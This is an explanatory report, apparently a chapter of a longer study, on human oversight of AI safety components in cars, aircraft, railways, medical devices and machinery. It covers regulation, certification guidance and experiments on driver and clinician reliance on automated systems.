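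Attention checks remain in dispute. In 2026, Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US government to act after NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year, according to the Turkish news report *ABD'li vekilden Tesla'nın Autopilot ve FSD sistemlerine ilişkin NHTSA'ya harekete geçme çağrısı*. If the videos are genuine, some drivers can fall asleep without the car stopping at once, though the videos can't show how common this is.

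### Remote staff for driverless cars

A driverless taxi has no supervisor on board, but people in an office can help it. In February 2026, US senator Ed Markey sent seven companies questions about these workers. His office says they give approvals or clarifications when a car is in a confusing situation, while the automated system remains responsible for the driving.

Waymo told the senator that about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The agents advise the car but do not control it directly. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that some US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but that Waymo had never used this outside training. The car can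 also reject suggestions from staff. Of the seven companies, only Tesla lets remote staff control the vehicle, according to Hawkins' *Robotaxi companies won't say how often remote operators intervene* (2026).

Waymo's figures work out to about 43 cars per agent. An agent who watched them all in turn could give each car 1.4 seconds a minute, so these agents can't supervise the way a Level 2 driver does. They respond to requests sent by the cars, and a car won't send a request about a problem it fails to detect.

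The companies have not disclosed how often staff help the cars, so outsiders cannot tell whether there are enough staff. If each car needed help once an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, Waymo's agents would be busy about a third of the time. At three requests per car per hour, they could not keep up, and cars would wait in traffic.

Senator Markey's office also found that the connection delay between cars and remote staff varied by company, and that each company apparently set its own safety limit. All seven companies claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The senator's staff doubt this because of an NTSB investigation of an incident with a Waymo car. If the senator's staff are right, remote assistance can add errors as well as correct them, and a safety case has to cover both effects.

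### Explanations for drivers and passengers

People might supervise a system better if they are told the reasons for its actions. In the experiment closest to the pedestrian-detector case, Koo and colleagues (2015) tested spoken messages on 64 participants in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Some participants heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both, and the rest heard no message.

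Drivers preferred the message that gave only the reason. They drove better with it than with the message that gave only the action, which led to poor driving. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. A manufacturer that chose between messages by surveying customers, as ALTAI suggests, would therefore probably pick the reason-only message, even though drivers were safer when they heard both.

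The timing of an explanation affects how much people trust an automated car. Du and colleagues (2019) gave 32 people in a simulator an explanation before the car acted, an explanation afterwards, or none. Trust was higher when the explanation came first, while anxiety and workload did not change. In a 2018 study by Körber, Prasch and Bengler, drivers who learned the reason for a takeover request afterwards felt they understood the system better but did not trust it more. Emergency braking for a pedestrian leaves little time to explain in advance. The message Borg and colleagues propose for SMIRK comes after the braking, so it can't help with the stop.

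Higher trust does not by itself make a car safer, and passengers may base their trust on the wrong evidence. Kaufman and colleagues showed simulated drives to 232 people and varied whether the car's explanations were correct. Wrong explanations lowered people's ratings of the driving, even though the driving was identical. A fluent explanation could probably also raise confidence in a car that drives badly, which is a concern for driving models whose stated reasons do not always match their actions.

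Omeiza and colleagues (2023) tested vague and specific explanations on 39 passengers. Both made people feel safer, but only the specific ones affected how much they wanted to take over the driving. Whether that effect is good depends on whether the passenger has controls and whether the car is making a mistake.

None of these results shows that explanations make drivers react faster. There is much better evidence that sounds and vibrations do, so if a system can give only one signal in an emergency, its supplier should choose an alert over an explanation.

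### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. The person protects the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them, so the policies legitimise flawed systems and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

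The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this criticism. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Yet the NTSB had found that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and that Uber had no effective measures to counter this. The comparison is imperfect because Elish's term concerns people with little control, and an attentive operator in Tempe would probably have had time to act.

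The criticism fits better when the supervisor lacks the time or information to act. Nobody could have used the alert that sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. A Waymo agent with 43 cars would be in a similar position if a law made that agent the overseer of each car.

Some argue that companies can make supervision work through better design, training and monitoring. Uber's changes after the crash support the part about design. It left the Volvo's emergency braking on, stopped holding back its own system's braking, returned to two operators and monitored their attention in real time. The NTSB concluded that keeping the Volvo system on reduced the risk. It recommends that Ford use monitoring that adds up short distractions over a longer period and can tell whether a driver is looking at a phone or the road.

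There is good evidence that driver monitoring gets drivers to look back at the road, but only for that effect. In Victor and colleagues' experiments, looking at the road was not enough to prevent crashes, and neither was training by instruction. Practice may help more, since people are much faster at their second takeover than at their first, but most car owners never rehearse one.

Green proposes that an agency should have to show that human oversight works before relying on it. Carmakers can already do this with ISO 26262's controllability classes. In Victor and colleagues' experiments, 72% of drivers avoided the crash, well below the 90% needed for "normally controllable". A manufacturer that got such a result with its own customers would have to rate the hazard as if the driver gave almost no protection, and develop the component to match that rating.

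## Aircraft and railways

Aircraft makers and railways can expect more of the person at the controls than car makers can, because airlines and train companies train and test their staff. A car maker has to design for anyone with a driving licence, including people who never practise taking over from the automation. Aviation and rail also have strong authorities that approve a product before it enters service. As with cars, the AI Act covers aircraft and trains in Section B, so its duties on transparency and oversight apply to them only through sector law. Aviation has made the most progress in writing that law.

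### Aviation levels and who has authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, published Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning in March 2024. The paper sets out what a company seeking approval should expect to demonstrate. It sorts AI systems by authority, meaning the ability to make decisions without another party's approval.

| Level | What the system does | User's authority | Example |
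|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full | Highlighting the runway in a camera image |
| 1B | Helps the user choose between options | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency that the pilot can accept or change |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full | Landing automatically, while the pilot can still abort |
| 2B | Makes some decisions itself under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
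| 3A | Decides and acts, and a person can override it after an alert | Limited | One operator supervising a fleet of drones |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | A drone flight that nobody monitors |

The EASA level applies to the whole system that the user works with, and it stays the same throughout a flight. EASA warns applicants not to split a system into small functions when classifying it, because the user was never meant to supervise some of them. A network that finds the runway therefore takes the level of the landing aid it is part of. This avoids the problem that Borg and colleagues had with ALTAI, where they had to ask who the "user" of a pedestrian detector was. An applicant who is unsure between two levels should assume the higher one.

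Human-factors requirements grow with the level. At Level 1A, the existing flight-deck design rules are enough. They require a design that prevents crew errors as far as possible and helps the crew deal with the errors they still make. Level 1B adds explanations for the crew. Level 2 adds objectives on how the crew and the system work together and handle errors and failures. Issue 2 has no guidance for Level 3.

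The requirements also depend on how much harm a failure could cause. Aviation expresses this as an assurance level, with A the strictest. EASA will at first accept AI components trained on labelled data only if they contain nothing at level A or B. The model must also be frozen at the time of approval. That would rule out anything like SMIRK's planned Federated version, which retrains in each car every night. A pilot's ability to override the component does not lift either restriction.

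### Explanations for engineers and for crews

EASA divides explainability by audience. Engineers, certifiers, maintenance staff and accident investigators need what it calls development and post-operations explainability. They want to know which inputs caused an output, where the model stops being reliable and whether the data was biased. They need a lot of detail and usually have time to study it.

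The agency mentions saliency maps as one possible method but calls such material illustrative, which is sensible given how many of these maps fail basic checks. Its firmer objectives concern measurements and records:

- The system indicates how confident it is in the component's output.
- It monitors whether its inputs are within the operational design domain, in their distribution as well as their range.
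- It monitors whether its outputs stay within the expected performance and confidence.
- It provides the data needed to explain its behaviour afterwards, including the results of this monitoring.

Recording should start no later than the system does and continue for as long as it operates. Investigators must be able to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs and find when cooperation with the crew broke down, which may require recording voices or the crew's actions. On an aircraft, the memory has to survive a crash. A car's event data recorder would have kept nothing about the phantom stop at the bus stop, whereas a system that met these objectives would have recorded it.

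EASA also wants airlines and manufacturers to use data recorded in normal service to spot any drift from the conditions in the training data before it causes an accident.

Pilots and air traffic controllers need operational explainability, which means explaining how the system reached its result in terms they can use while working. The agency proposes judging such an explanation by its level of abstraction and by whether it is understandable, relevant, timely and valid. A pilot on final approach might need only the message "runway not confirmed", while an investigator would want the image and the confidence score.

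The agency requires these explanations on the grounds that people lose track of a system's logic as it gains authority. It expects explanations to help with trust, but accepts that some, such as a warning that the system is malfunctioning, should not increase trust. This part of the guidance is based more on reasoning than on measurements. The driving experiments did not show that explanations make people react faster, so a flight deck still needs a plain alert for anything urgent.

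### A landing aid, from camera to pilot

One of EASA's use cases is a visual landing guidance system developed with the company Daedalean. Suppose that a similar system uses a camera and a neural network to find the runway in clear weather, and that a low sun blinds the camera during the approach. The duties could fall as follows:

| Part | Duty | Response to the low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Output the runway's position with a confidence level, check its own inputs, supply data for the recorder | Reports that the image is outside its design domain |
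| Flight deck | Display the guidance, withdraw it when it is unreliable, alert the crew | Removes the runway symbol and sounds an alert |
| Pilot | Compare the guidance with the view outside and the other instruments, decide whether to land | Continues by eye or goes around for another approach |

The pilot has more time than a driver facing a pedestrian. An aircraft approaching at 140 knots on a normal 3° slope descends at about 3.8 metres a second. If the pilot has to decide at 200 feet, the aircraft is about 16 seconds from the ground. The pilot cannot use all of that time, because the aircraft keeps sinking for a moment after the pilot starts to climb away.

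The same network could be used in systems at several levels. A system that only draws the runway on a display is at Level 1A. One that recommends landing or going around is at Level 1B, and one that flies the landing itself under the pilot's oversight is at Level 2A. Each step requires more of the flight deck and the crew. The network's errors may also become more dangerous, which could raise the assurance level above what the agency accepts.

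The hardest failure to catch is a confident wrong answer. If the network mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway with high confidence, nothing triggers an alert on the flight deck. The pilot can notice the error by looking out of the window in clear weather, but not in fog. A company that extended the aid to fog would therefore lose its human check just when the camera was least reliable, and would need an independent source, such as radio guidance from the ground.

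Researchers are also looking for evidence inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes that, as a minimum condition for approval, such a model's internal representation must separate content from style. Roughly, the position of the runway is content and the lighting is style. The researchers trained a network to locate points on a runway and examined whether its predictions relied mostly on content. They also propose monitoring the representation in flight, alongside checks on the design domain and the output. Examining the representation could expose a network that recognises runways by the colour of the surrounding grass. That would help engineers and certifiers, but a pilot needs only the resulting alert.

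### From guidance to rules

EASA began turning its guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the consultation lasted three months and that the proposal is the first of two stages. The second is to fit the general specifications into the rules for each part of aviation.

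According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone-trade blog, EASA's proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. It leaves out systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described the specifications as a proposal. It also warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. Asking this would have exposed the weakness in Uber's arrangements before the Tempe crash.

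Guidance for Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the *Concept Paper*, which covers operations where the user is remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, describes two new forms of oversight. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system monitors in place of a person.

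Both are meant to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. Delegated oversight is the more doubtful of the two, because the Article is about people being able to oversee a system in use. An independent monitor may well be safer than a tired human, but calling it human oversight uses the term too loosely. It would be clearer to treat the monitor as a technical safeguard and say that nobody is overseeing the flight in real time.

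Industry is writing a matching standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, for developing and certifying aviation products that contain machine learning. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has worked on AI since 2019. It opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's annual report, posted that month, still listed ED-324 as under development (EUROCAE, 2026).

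The committee is covering human factors in a separate report, which EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists as a draft due by the end of 2026. Supporting information for the standard is due in June 2027. Component suppliers may therefore have an agreed method for training and testing a network before they have one for deciding what the crew should see.

The first approvals will probably be for modest functions. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names runway-overrun warnings, followed by the detection of other traffic. Pilots still decide how to respond to a warning.

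### Railways and the empty cab

Railways describe automation in four grades, which *Safety First* (2026) sets out for urban transit:

- In grade 1, a driver controls the train and watches for obstacles.
- In grade 2, the system controls the running of the train, and a driver stays in the cab to watch the track and deal with problems.
- In grade 3, there is no driver, but an attendant on board can step in.
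- In grade 4, the train runs without any staff on board.

Some metros have run driverless trains at grade 4 for decades, mostly because barriers and tunnels keep people off the track. A regional line has level crossings, animals and walkers, so a driverless train needs a way to detect obstacles that a driver would otherwise see. According to Fraunhofer's *safe.trAIn* page, railways expect a serious staff shortage, and driverless trains could allow some closed routes to reopen.

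The human role then moves from the cab to a control room. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) describes tests of automatic stabling, in which a train parks itself between services. The train made 49 runs at grade 4, covering about 392 km in 9 hours and 45 minutes. A safety driver stayed on board, and remote drivers took part in some scenarios to test the fallback. After initial debugging, the train could complete a full day's operation, including coupling and uncoupling.

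The tests covered 392 km, mostly in daylight on dry or slightly wet track, at an average of about 40 km/h. They show that the operation works, but the distance is far too short to measure rare failures. Even if the train had detected every obstacle, the tests would rule out only miss rates above about one per 130 km, with 95% confidence.

Physics limits what a remote driver can do at higher speeds. The formula from the braking example also works for trains. The figures below assume a deceleration of 0.8 m/s², a tenth of the value for the car, and a remote driver who needs 5 seconds to understand the scene and brake:

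| Speed | Stopping distance | Latest start of braking | Detection range needed with a remote driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 77 m | 6.9 s before impact | 133 m |
| 80 km/h | 309 m | 13.9 s before impact | 420 m |
| 120 km/h | 694 m | 20.8 s before impact | 861 m |

At 120 km/h, asking a remote driver before braking adds 167 metres to the distance at which the detector has to recognise an obstacle. It makes more sense for the train to brake at once and for the remote driver to decide when it can move again. For that decision, the driver needs an explanation, such as an image of what the train stopped for.

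### How to argue that the detector is safe

Under Regulation 402/2013, the EU's rules for assessing railway risks, a company can argue that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing its system with a similar one that is already acceptably safe, or estimating the risk explicitly.

safe.trAIn (2025), a German research project on driverless regional trains, noted that the rail sector did not yet have a safety standard for AI-based perception that companies could follow.

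The human driver is the obvious system for comparison. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, point out that the Regulation allows this simplified route if the new system's functions and interfaces are similar to those of the driver it replaces. Hardly anyone had published measurements of how well drivers detect obstacles, so the two researchers, who work at Germany's Federal Railway Authority, released 711 measurements from controlled experiments. These give drivers' reaction times and their distance from the obstacle at various speeds, with obstacles of different sizes and contrasts.

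This gives a supplier a measurable target for the component, which car suppliers usually lack. But the target can be low. On a bend, a driver may be unable to see a person 694 metres ahead, so a detector could match the driver's performance without preventing any of the collisions the driver would have had.

The comparison also covers only part of the driver's work. *Beyond object identification* (2024) argues that a driver both detects an object and judges whether it poses a risk of collision. A worker in a safety vest who has stepped clear of the track is a different hazard from a child playing beside it. If a detector correctly reports both as "person", some other part of the train has to make that judgement, and the safety case has to cover that part too.

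For an explicit estimate, a company can use several detectors. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) proposes redundant channels for driverless freight trains that fail independently of each other. If each of two channels misses an obstacle with probability p, and the train brakes when either reports one, the chance that both miss it is

P = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With p at 1% and no correlation, both channels miss one obstacle in 10,000. A correlation of only 0.1 makes this about eleven times as frequent. Fog or shared training data could easily cause such a correlation, so the evidence for independence matters as much as the error rate of each channel.

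### What safe.trAIn could and could not show

safe.trAIn tried to build a complete safety argument for an obstacle detector. Its method, which *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) introduced, starts from a list of known weaknesses of AI, such as mislabelled data or a lack of robustness. For each weakness, the team does the following:

1. It works out what the weakness means for this train. For robustness, fog and heavy rain matter on a regional line but not inside a factory.
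2. It sets a requirement that someone can check, where possible with a threshold.
3. It assigns a test or measure to a stage of development or operation.
4. It adds the result to the safety case, which an independent assessor examines before the train enters service.

In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) judge that existing methods were enough for many of the concerns, including overfitting, biased or mislabelled data, robustness and a lack of explainability. For transparency towards the people involved, they rely on documentation and a user manual that describes the basics of how the model reaches its decisions. Their conclusion about explainability looks optimistic, since a team can evaluate explanations without establishing that they are faithful to the network.

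The team could not show that it had dealt with some of the other concerns, including the gap between synthetic and real data and unreliable behaviour in corner cases. Dealing with corner cases would require a way to find them and a monitor that reliably recognises unfamiliar scenes. The project did not address the model's uncertainty.

The first of these gaps is especially awkward because, according to DIN's *safe.trAIn* page, the project developed its grade 4 train as a concept and validated it in a virtual test field. SMIRK's safety case has the same limit. Zeller and Schnitzer, who work at the train maker Siemens, also cite that safety case as a warning, because its argument is huge even for such a narrow design domain and they find it unclear whether the argument is complete. They accept that their own list of concerns has a similar weakness, since nobody can prove that it is complete.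 The list does at least show an assessor which problems remain unsolved, which a general statement that the detector has passed its tests would not.

Setting thresholds was also difficult, because it is often unclear how a weakness in the model affects the safety of the whole train. Experts therefore have to use their judgement. Car suppliers have the same problem.

### Compared with cars

| | Cars | Aircraft | Railways |
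|---|---|---|---|
| Person in charge | Anyone with a licence | A pilot trained for the aircraft | A trained driver, on board or remote |
| Time in the examples | 4 s from alert to impact | 16 s from decision height to the ground | 21 s before impact just to stop from 120 km/h |
| Usual fallback | Brake or stop, with traffic behind | Climb away and try again | Stop and wait |
| Who rules out a requirement | The supplier, under ALTAI | The applicant, subject to EASA's approval | The company, subject to an independent assessment |

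Training makes it more reasonable to give a person a demanding role. EASA wants applicants to state each user's responsibilities and the training and skills that user is assumed to have, and to involve users' representatives in the design. A car maker can state the same assumptions but cannot make its customers meet them.

However, training does not remove the basic weakness of human supervision. Uber's operator in Tempe was an employee with instructions, and she still looked away. Skills can also fade when a machine does most of the work, and Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists the risk of de-skilling among the points an assessment must cover. A virtual co-pilot would also remove one of the two pilots who now check each other, as Uber's staffing cut did with its operators.

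Extra time helps only if the person can use it. Pilots can spend some of their 16 seconds judging whether to land, but the train needs all 21 of its seconds to brake. An obstacle detector on a fast train is therefore more like automatic emergency braking than a landing aid.

The greatest difference is who may declare a requirement inapplicable. Company X could mark an ALTAI question "not applicable" on its own authority. In aviation, an applicant must always carry out the full trustworthiness analysis, including an ethics assessment that draws on a version of ALTAI adapted to aviation. The AI level and the assurance level determine the depth of the other requirements, and the applicant must justify its choice of AI level.

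Emergency braking would be hard to classify under this scheme. At Level 2, the user must be able to intervene in every action. A driver may cancel the braking, but at 50 km/h the car has almost stopped by the time the driver reacts. The rule for doubtful cases would move the function up to Level 3, where a company could no longer base its safety case on the driver's supervision.

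## Medical devices and industrial machinery

Many medical and industrial components would be easier to place in aviation's scheme than emergency braking is. Medical AI often advises a clinician who has time to disagree, while a camera that protects workers from a robot has to stop the robot before anyone could approve it.

Machinery has been in Section B of the EU AI Act's product list since July 2026, but medical devices are still in Section A. Articles 13 and 14 will apply directly to medical devices from August 2028 unless a pending reform moves the devices to Section B too.

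### How device law and the AI Act combine

MDCG 2025-6 is the main guidance on the overlap between medical device law and the AI Act. It comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states, and was endorsed by the Act's AI Board, but it is not legally binding. It interprets the two laws as applying at the same time (MDCG, 2025). Device law covers the safety and clinical performance of the whole device, and the AI Act adds requirements for risks specific to AI. The manufacturer can use one set of technical documentation to meet both.

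The device's risk class largely determines whether its AI is high-risk. Device law requires devices in Class IIa and above to be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against the law. This meets the Act's condition on third-party assessment. Most Class I devices need no such check, so AI in them is not high-risk under this rule. AI in a device that a hospital makes for its own use is also not high-risk under this rule, even if the same model would be high-risk when a company sold it.

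Device law also covers private users, whom the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes. A patient who uses an AI insulin calculator at home is a "user" under device law, which requires the manufacturer to consider what lay users know and whether they need training.

MDCG treats human oversight as a way of controlling risk, so it is subject to the fixed order of priority for risk controls. The manufacturer first removes risks through design, then adds protective measures such as alarms, and relies on information and warnings only for the risks that remain. If a tumour detector misses small lesions, for example, its maker has to improve the detector or restrict its use as far as possible before relying on an instruction in the manual that a radiologist should check every scan.

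According to the guidance, an override can also be dangerous. The software of a highly autonomous surgical robot should not allow human intervention in critical parts of an operation if that would leave the patient at risk. The manufacturer has to address this in its risk assessment. VDA made a similar point about emergency braking, but this guidance gives manufacturers a basis for limiting the override.

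MDCG goes further than the Act's wording on explainability. It treats it as a binding obligation and expects manufacturers to ensure that deployers can understand the AI's logic, limitations and behaviour. A manufacturer of a black-box device could reasonably rely on the words "where applicable" in Article 13, but may have to defend that reading to its notified body.

### The proposal to move medical devices

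The Commission published its proposed reform of device law, COM(2025) 1023, on 16 December 2025, which Trevino discusses in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. The proposal would move medical devices to Section B, so the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly.

*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, a September 2026 statement from TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing organisations, objects that Parliament and member states had agreed only in May to keep medical devices fully under the Act. It also argues that the Commission would have to reintroduce existing requirements, and that nobody knows how many would return. The association's members earn money from testing, but the concern about a gap is reasonable. When legislators moved machinery, they set a deadline for replacement rules.

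The European Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee supports removing requirements that appear in both laws and wants the Commission to write tailored rules for AI devices through delegated acts. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. These proposals cannot become law until Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

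Another part of the proposal could take some software out of the high-risk category even if medical devices stayed in Section A. Device law now puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher. AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi* explains that the proposal would classify such software by how serious the patient's condition is and how significant the output is to their care. Software that only informs or guides care in non-serious situations would fall into Class I, where manufacturers declare compliance themselves. Without assessment by a notified body, its AI would no longer meet the Act's second condition. Parliament may limit this effect, since the amendments in its July draft report are unlikely to expand Class I much, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

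### The American test of independent review

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation can determine whether the software is a medical device at all. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes decision-support software that meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets them in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance whose latest version dates from 29 January. The software must meet all four:

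1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as laboratory results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

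The first criterion excludes a neural network that reads X-rays, however well it explains its output. Software for patients fails the third criterion. A product that fails a criterion is a device, which the FDA can regulate, but failing doesn't make the product illegal.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, the inputs, and the method behind the software's recommendations. Developers should also describe the data and validation results in plain language, and point out missing or unexpected information about the individual patient. This guidance applies to proprietary software too. The aim is to let a doctor judge whether the evidence fits the patient without having to trace every calculation in a network.

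One qualifying example is software that uses a patient's diagnosis of end-stage kidney disease, laboratory results and demographic details to list treatment options from practice guidelines. The doctor can see which guideline it used, how the patient's data match the criteria for each option, and whether anything was missing from the record. The decision isn't urgent. If the software suggests a treatment based on an old laboratory result, a doctor who knows of a newer one can reject the suggestion.

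In one failing example, software suggests follow-up options after a routine mammogram. It passes the first criterion because it uses the radiologist's written findings, not the image. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the doctor has time to think. But the doctor can't see which parts of the record the software considered, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The large dataset doesn't make up for this, because the doctor can't tell whether its results apply to, for instance, a patient with unusually dense breasts.

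The mammogram developer could probably fix these defects by disclosing more. Disclosure would not help the developer of a sepsis or stroke alarm, because the FDA considers it unlikely that a clinician making an urgent decision has enough time to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA also notes that time pressure increases automation bias.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticises the FDA for leaving "time-critical" undefined. The FDA's examples suggest that the limit can be as long as a day. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from ordinary clinical data, but it does intend to enforce them if the tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

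If the kidney software used a trained model, the EU would currently put it in Class IIa or higher and therefore treat it as high-risk, even though the doctor makes the decision. Its manufacturer would have to support human oversight and undergo an independent check. The American rule relies more heavily on the doctor, so it matters more there whether doctors notice mistakes.

### Do clinicians catch the model's errors?

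Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in JAMA. They gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians saw AI predictions, some from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one that, for example, diagnosed pneumonia too readily in older patients. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

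| What clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). These were online cases, so clinicians could not examine the patient or order another test. They could still review the basis for the model's output, but mostly did not use it to correct the model.

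An explanation can also make good advice more persuasive without helping people reject bad advice. In *Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024), 220 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time if the explanation highlighted part of the image, and 85.3% if it compared the image with typical examples. When the advice was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively.

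Explanations in words have had better results overall. In a 2025 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists assessed cases with or without help from a language model. Its step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy by 12.2% compared with no AI, and by 7.2% compared with a diagnosis alone. But if a model is usually right, an explanation can raise overall accuracy by making people agree with it more often, even if they catch no more of its errors.

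Training does not seem to solve the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomised 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. One group received ChatGPT's normal recommendations for six cases, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. Mean diagnostic reasoning scores were 84.9% and 73.3% respectively, and the difference after adjustment was 14 percentage points. The trial was small and had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped, only that the errors still had a large effect on trained physicians.

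A different approach is to hide predictions that are probably wrong. Jabbour and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*. The clinicians' accuracy was 66% without AI, fell to 56% when they saw inaccurate predictions, and recovered to 64% when the system withheld those predictions and notified them that it had. Withholding predictions worked better than the heat maps in the earlier study, though the two experiments are not directly comparable.

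Clinicians who knew that the system had withheld a prediction missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than clinicians who had no AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. SMIRK's safety cage also increased misses. A medical supplier that adds such a monitor should therefore test both how often it rejects predictions and how clinicians respond.

These results weaken the assumption behind the FDA's fourth criterion. A doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation may still follow a wrong one. The agency says developers may need usability testing in some cases. A stronger test would include deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many of them doctors reject.

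### What machinery law requires of learning systems

The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It has its own rules for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy:

- They must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- They must record data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer has to be able to show to authorities for a year.
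- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

The manufacturer also sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A robot could therefore learn to stack boxes faster, but not to ignore people near the edge of its work area.

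The Regulation also requires such a machine, where relevant, to communicate to operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand. This suits a mobile robot that signals it is about to turn because a pallet is blocking its path. It is much less useful for an emergency stop, when the worker needs the robot to stop before it explains why.

Safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour need a third-party check, whatever standards the manufacturer follows. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers a network trained once and then frozen. A supplier could argue that a frozen network no longer evolves, but the better argument is for including it, because its behaviour still came from data and is therefore hard to test. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing about AI in machines and robots, advise companies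 with borderline cases to settle the legal classification early.

#### Supervising autonomous mobile machines

An autonomous mobile machine, such as a driverless forklift or tractor, works without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, it must have a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor and alerts them to present or impending danger. If that function is inactive, the machine must not be able to operate.

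The supervisor is deliberately limited to stopping the machine, starting it, or moving it to a safe position and state. They can do this only when they can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and its protective devices are working. These limits prevent a remote worker from, for example, steering a forklift through an aisle they can't see.

A forklift moving at 2 metres a second travels 10 metres in the 5 seconds a remote supervisor takes to understand the scene, so the supervisor isn't the main protection against hitting somebody. The Regulation therefore requires such machines to work inside a protected enclosure, to detect people and obstacles themselves, or both. The supervisor is more useful for problems where the machine can stop and wait for help, such as a fallen pallet.

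### What changed for machinery in 2026

Before the 2026 amendment, a camera that detects people near a machine could have fallen directly under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's high-risk requirements. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, explains that manufacturers should in principle no longer need a separate AI Act assessment for such a safety component. Machinery law becomes the main framework for both the component and the machine.

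Parliament or the member states can block the AI requirements that the Commission has to add to machinery law. They have two months from receiving the text and can extend this period by two more. EUROGIP cautions that the result will depend on what the Commission writes and how it adapts the requirements to machines. Article 14 has little on functions that act faster than people, so the Commission could use this text to state what oversight means for such functions.

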